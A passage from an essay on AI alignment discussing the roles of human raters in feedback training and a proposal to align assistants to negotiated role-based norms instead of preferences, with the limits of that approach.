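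This division of labour fits partial convergence fairly well. Where all reasonable corrections favour the same answer, raters can serve as useful evidence of it. Where reasonable people still disagree and no independent standard settles the question, Coyne says the evidence role no longer fits, and either the designers or a representative group must decide. He leaves open how to weigh the separate answers when they conflict, but suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that too.

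Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They propose training AI systems to meet norms suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of training them to satisfy preferences. The people affected would negotiate these norms. Pharmacists already work to standards of this kind. A good pharmacist won't sell a customer antibiotics for a cold, however much the customer wants them. A rater would then judge whether an answer meets the standard for an assistant, regardless of how much he enjoyed any praise in it.

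Correction would still be needed under this proposal. A rater who believes that antibiotics cure colds will misapply even a perfect norm about accurate medical advice. The norms can also be unjust, as when slaveholders negotiate them only with one another. To object to such an agreement, one has to appeal to what people would accept if they considered everyone it affects, which is again an appeal to a corrected standpoint.
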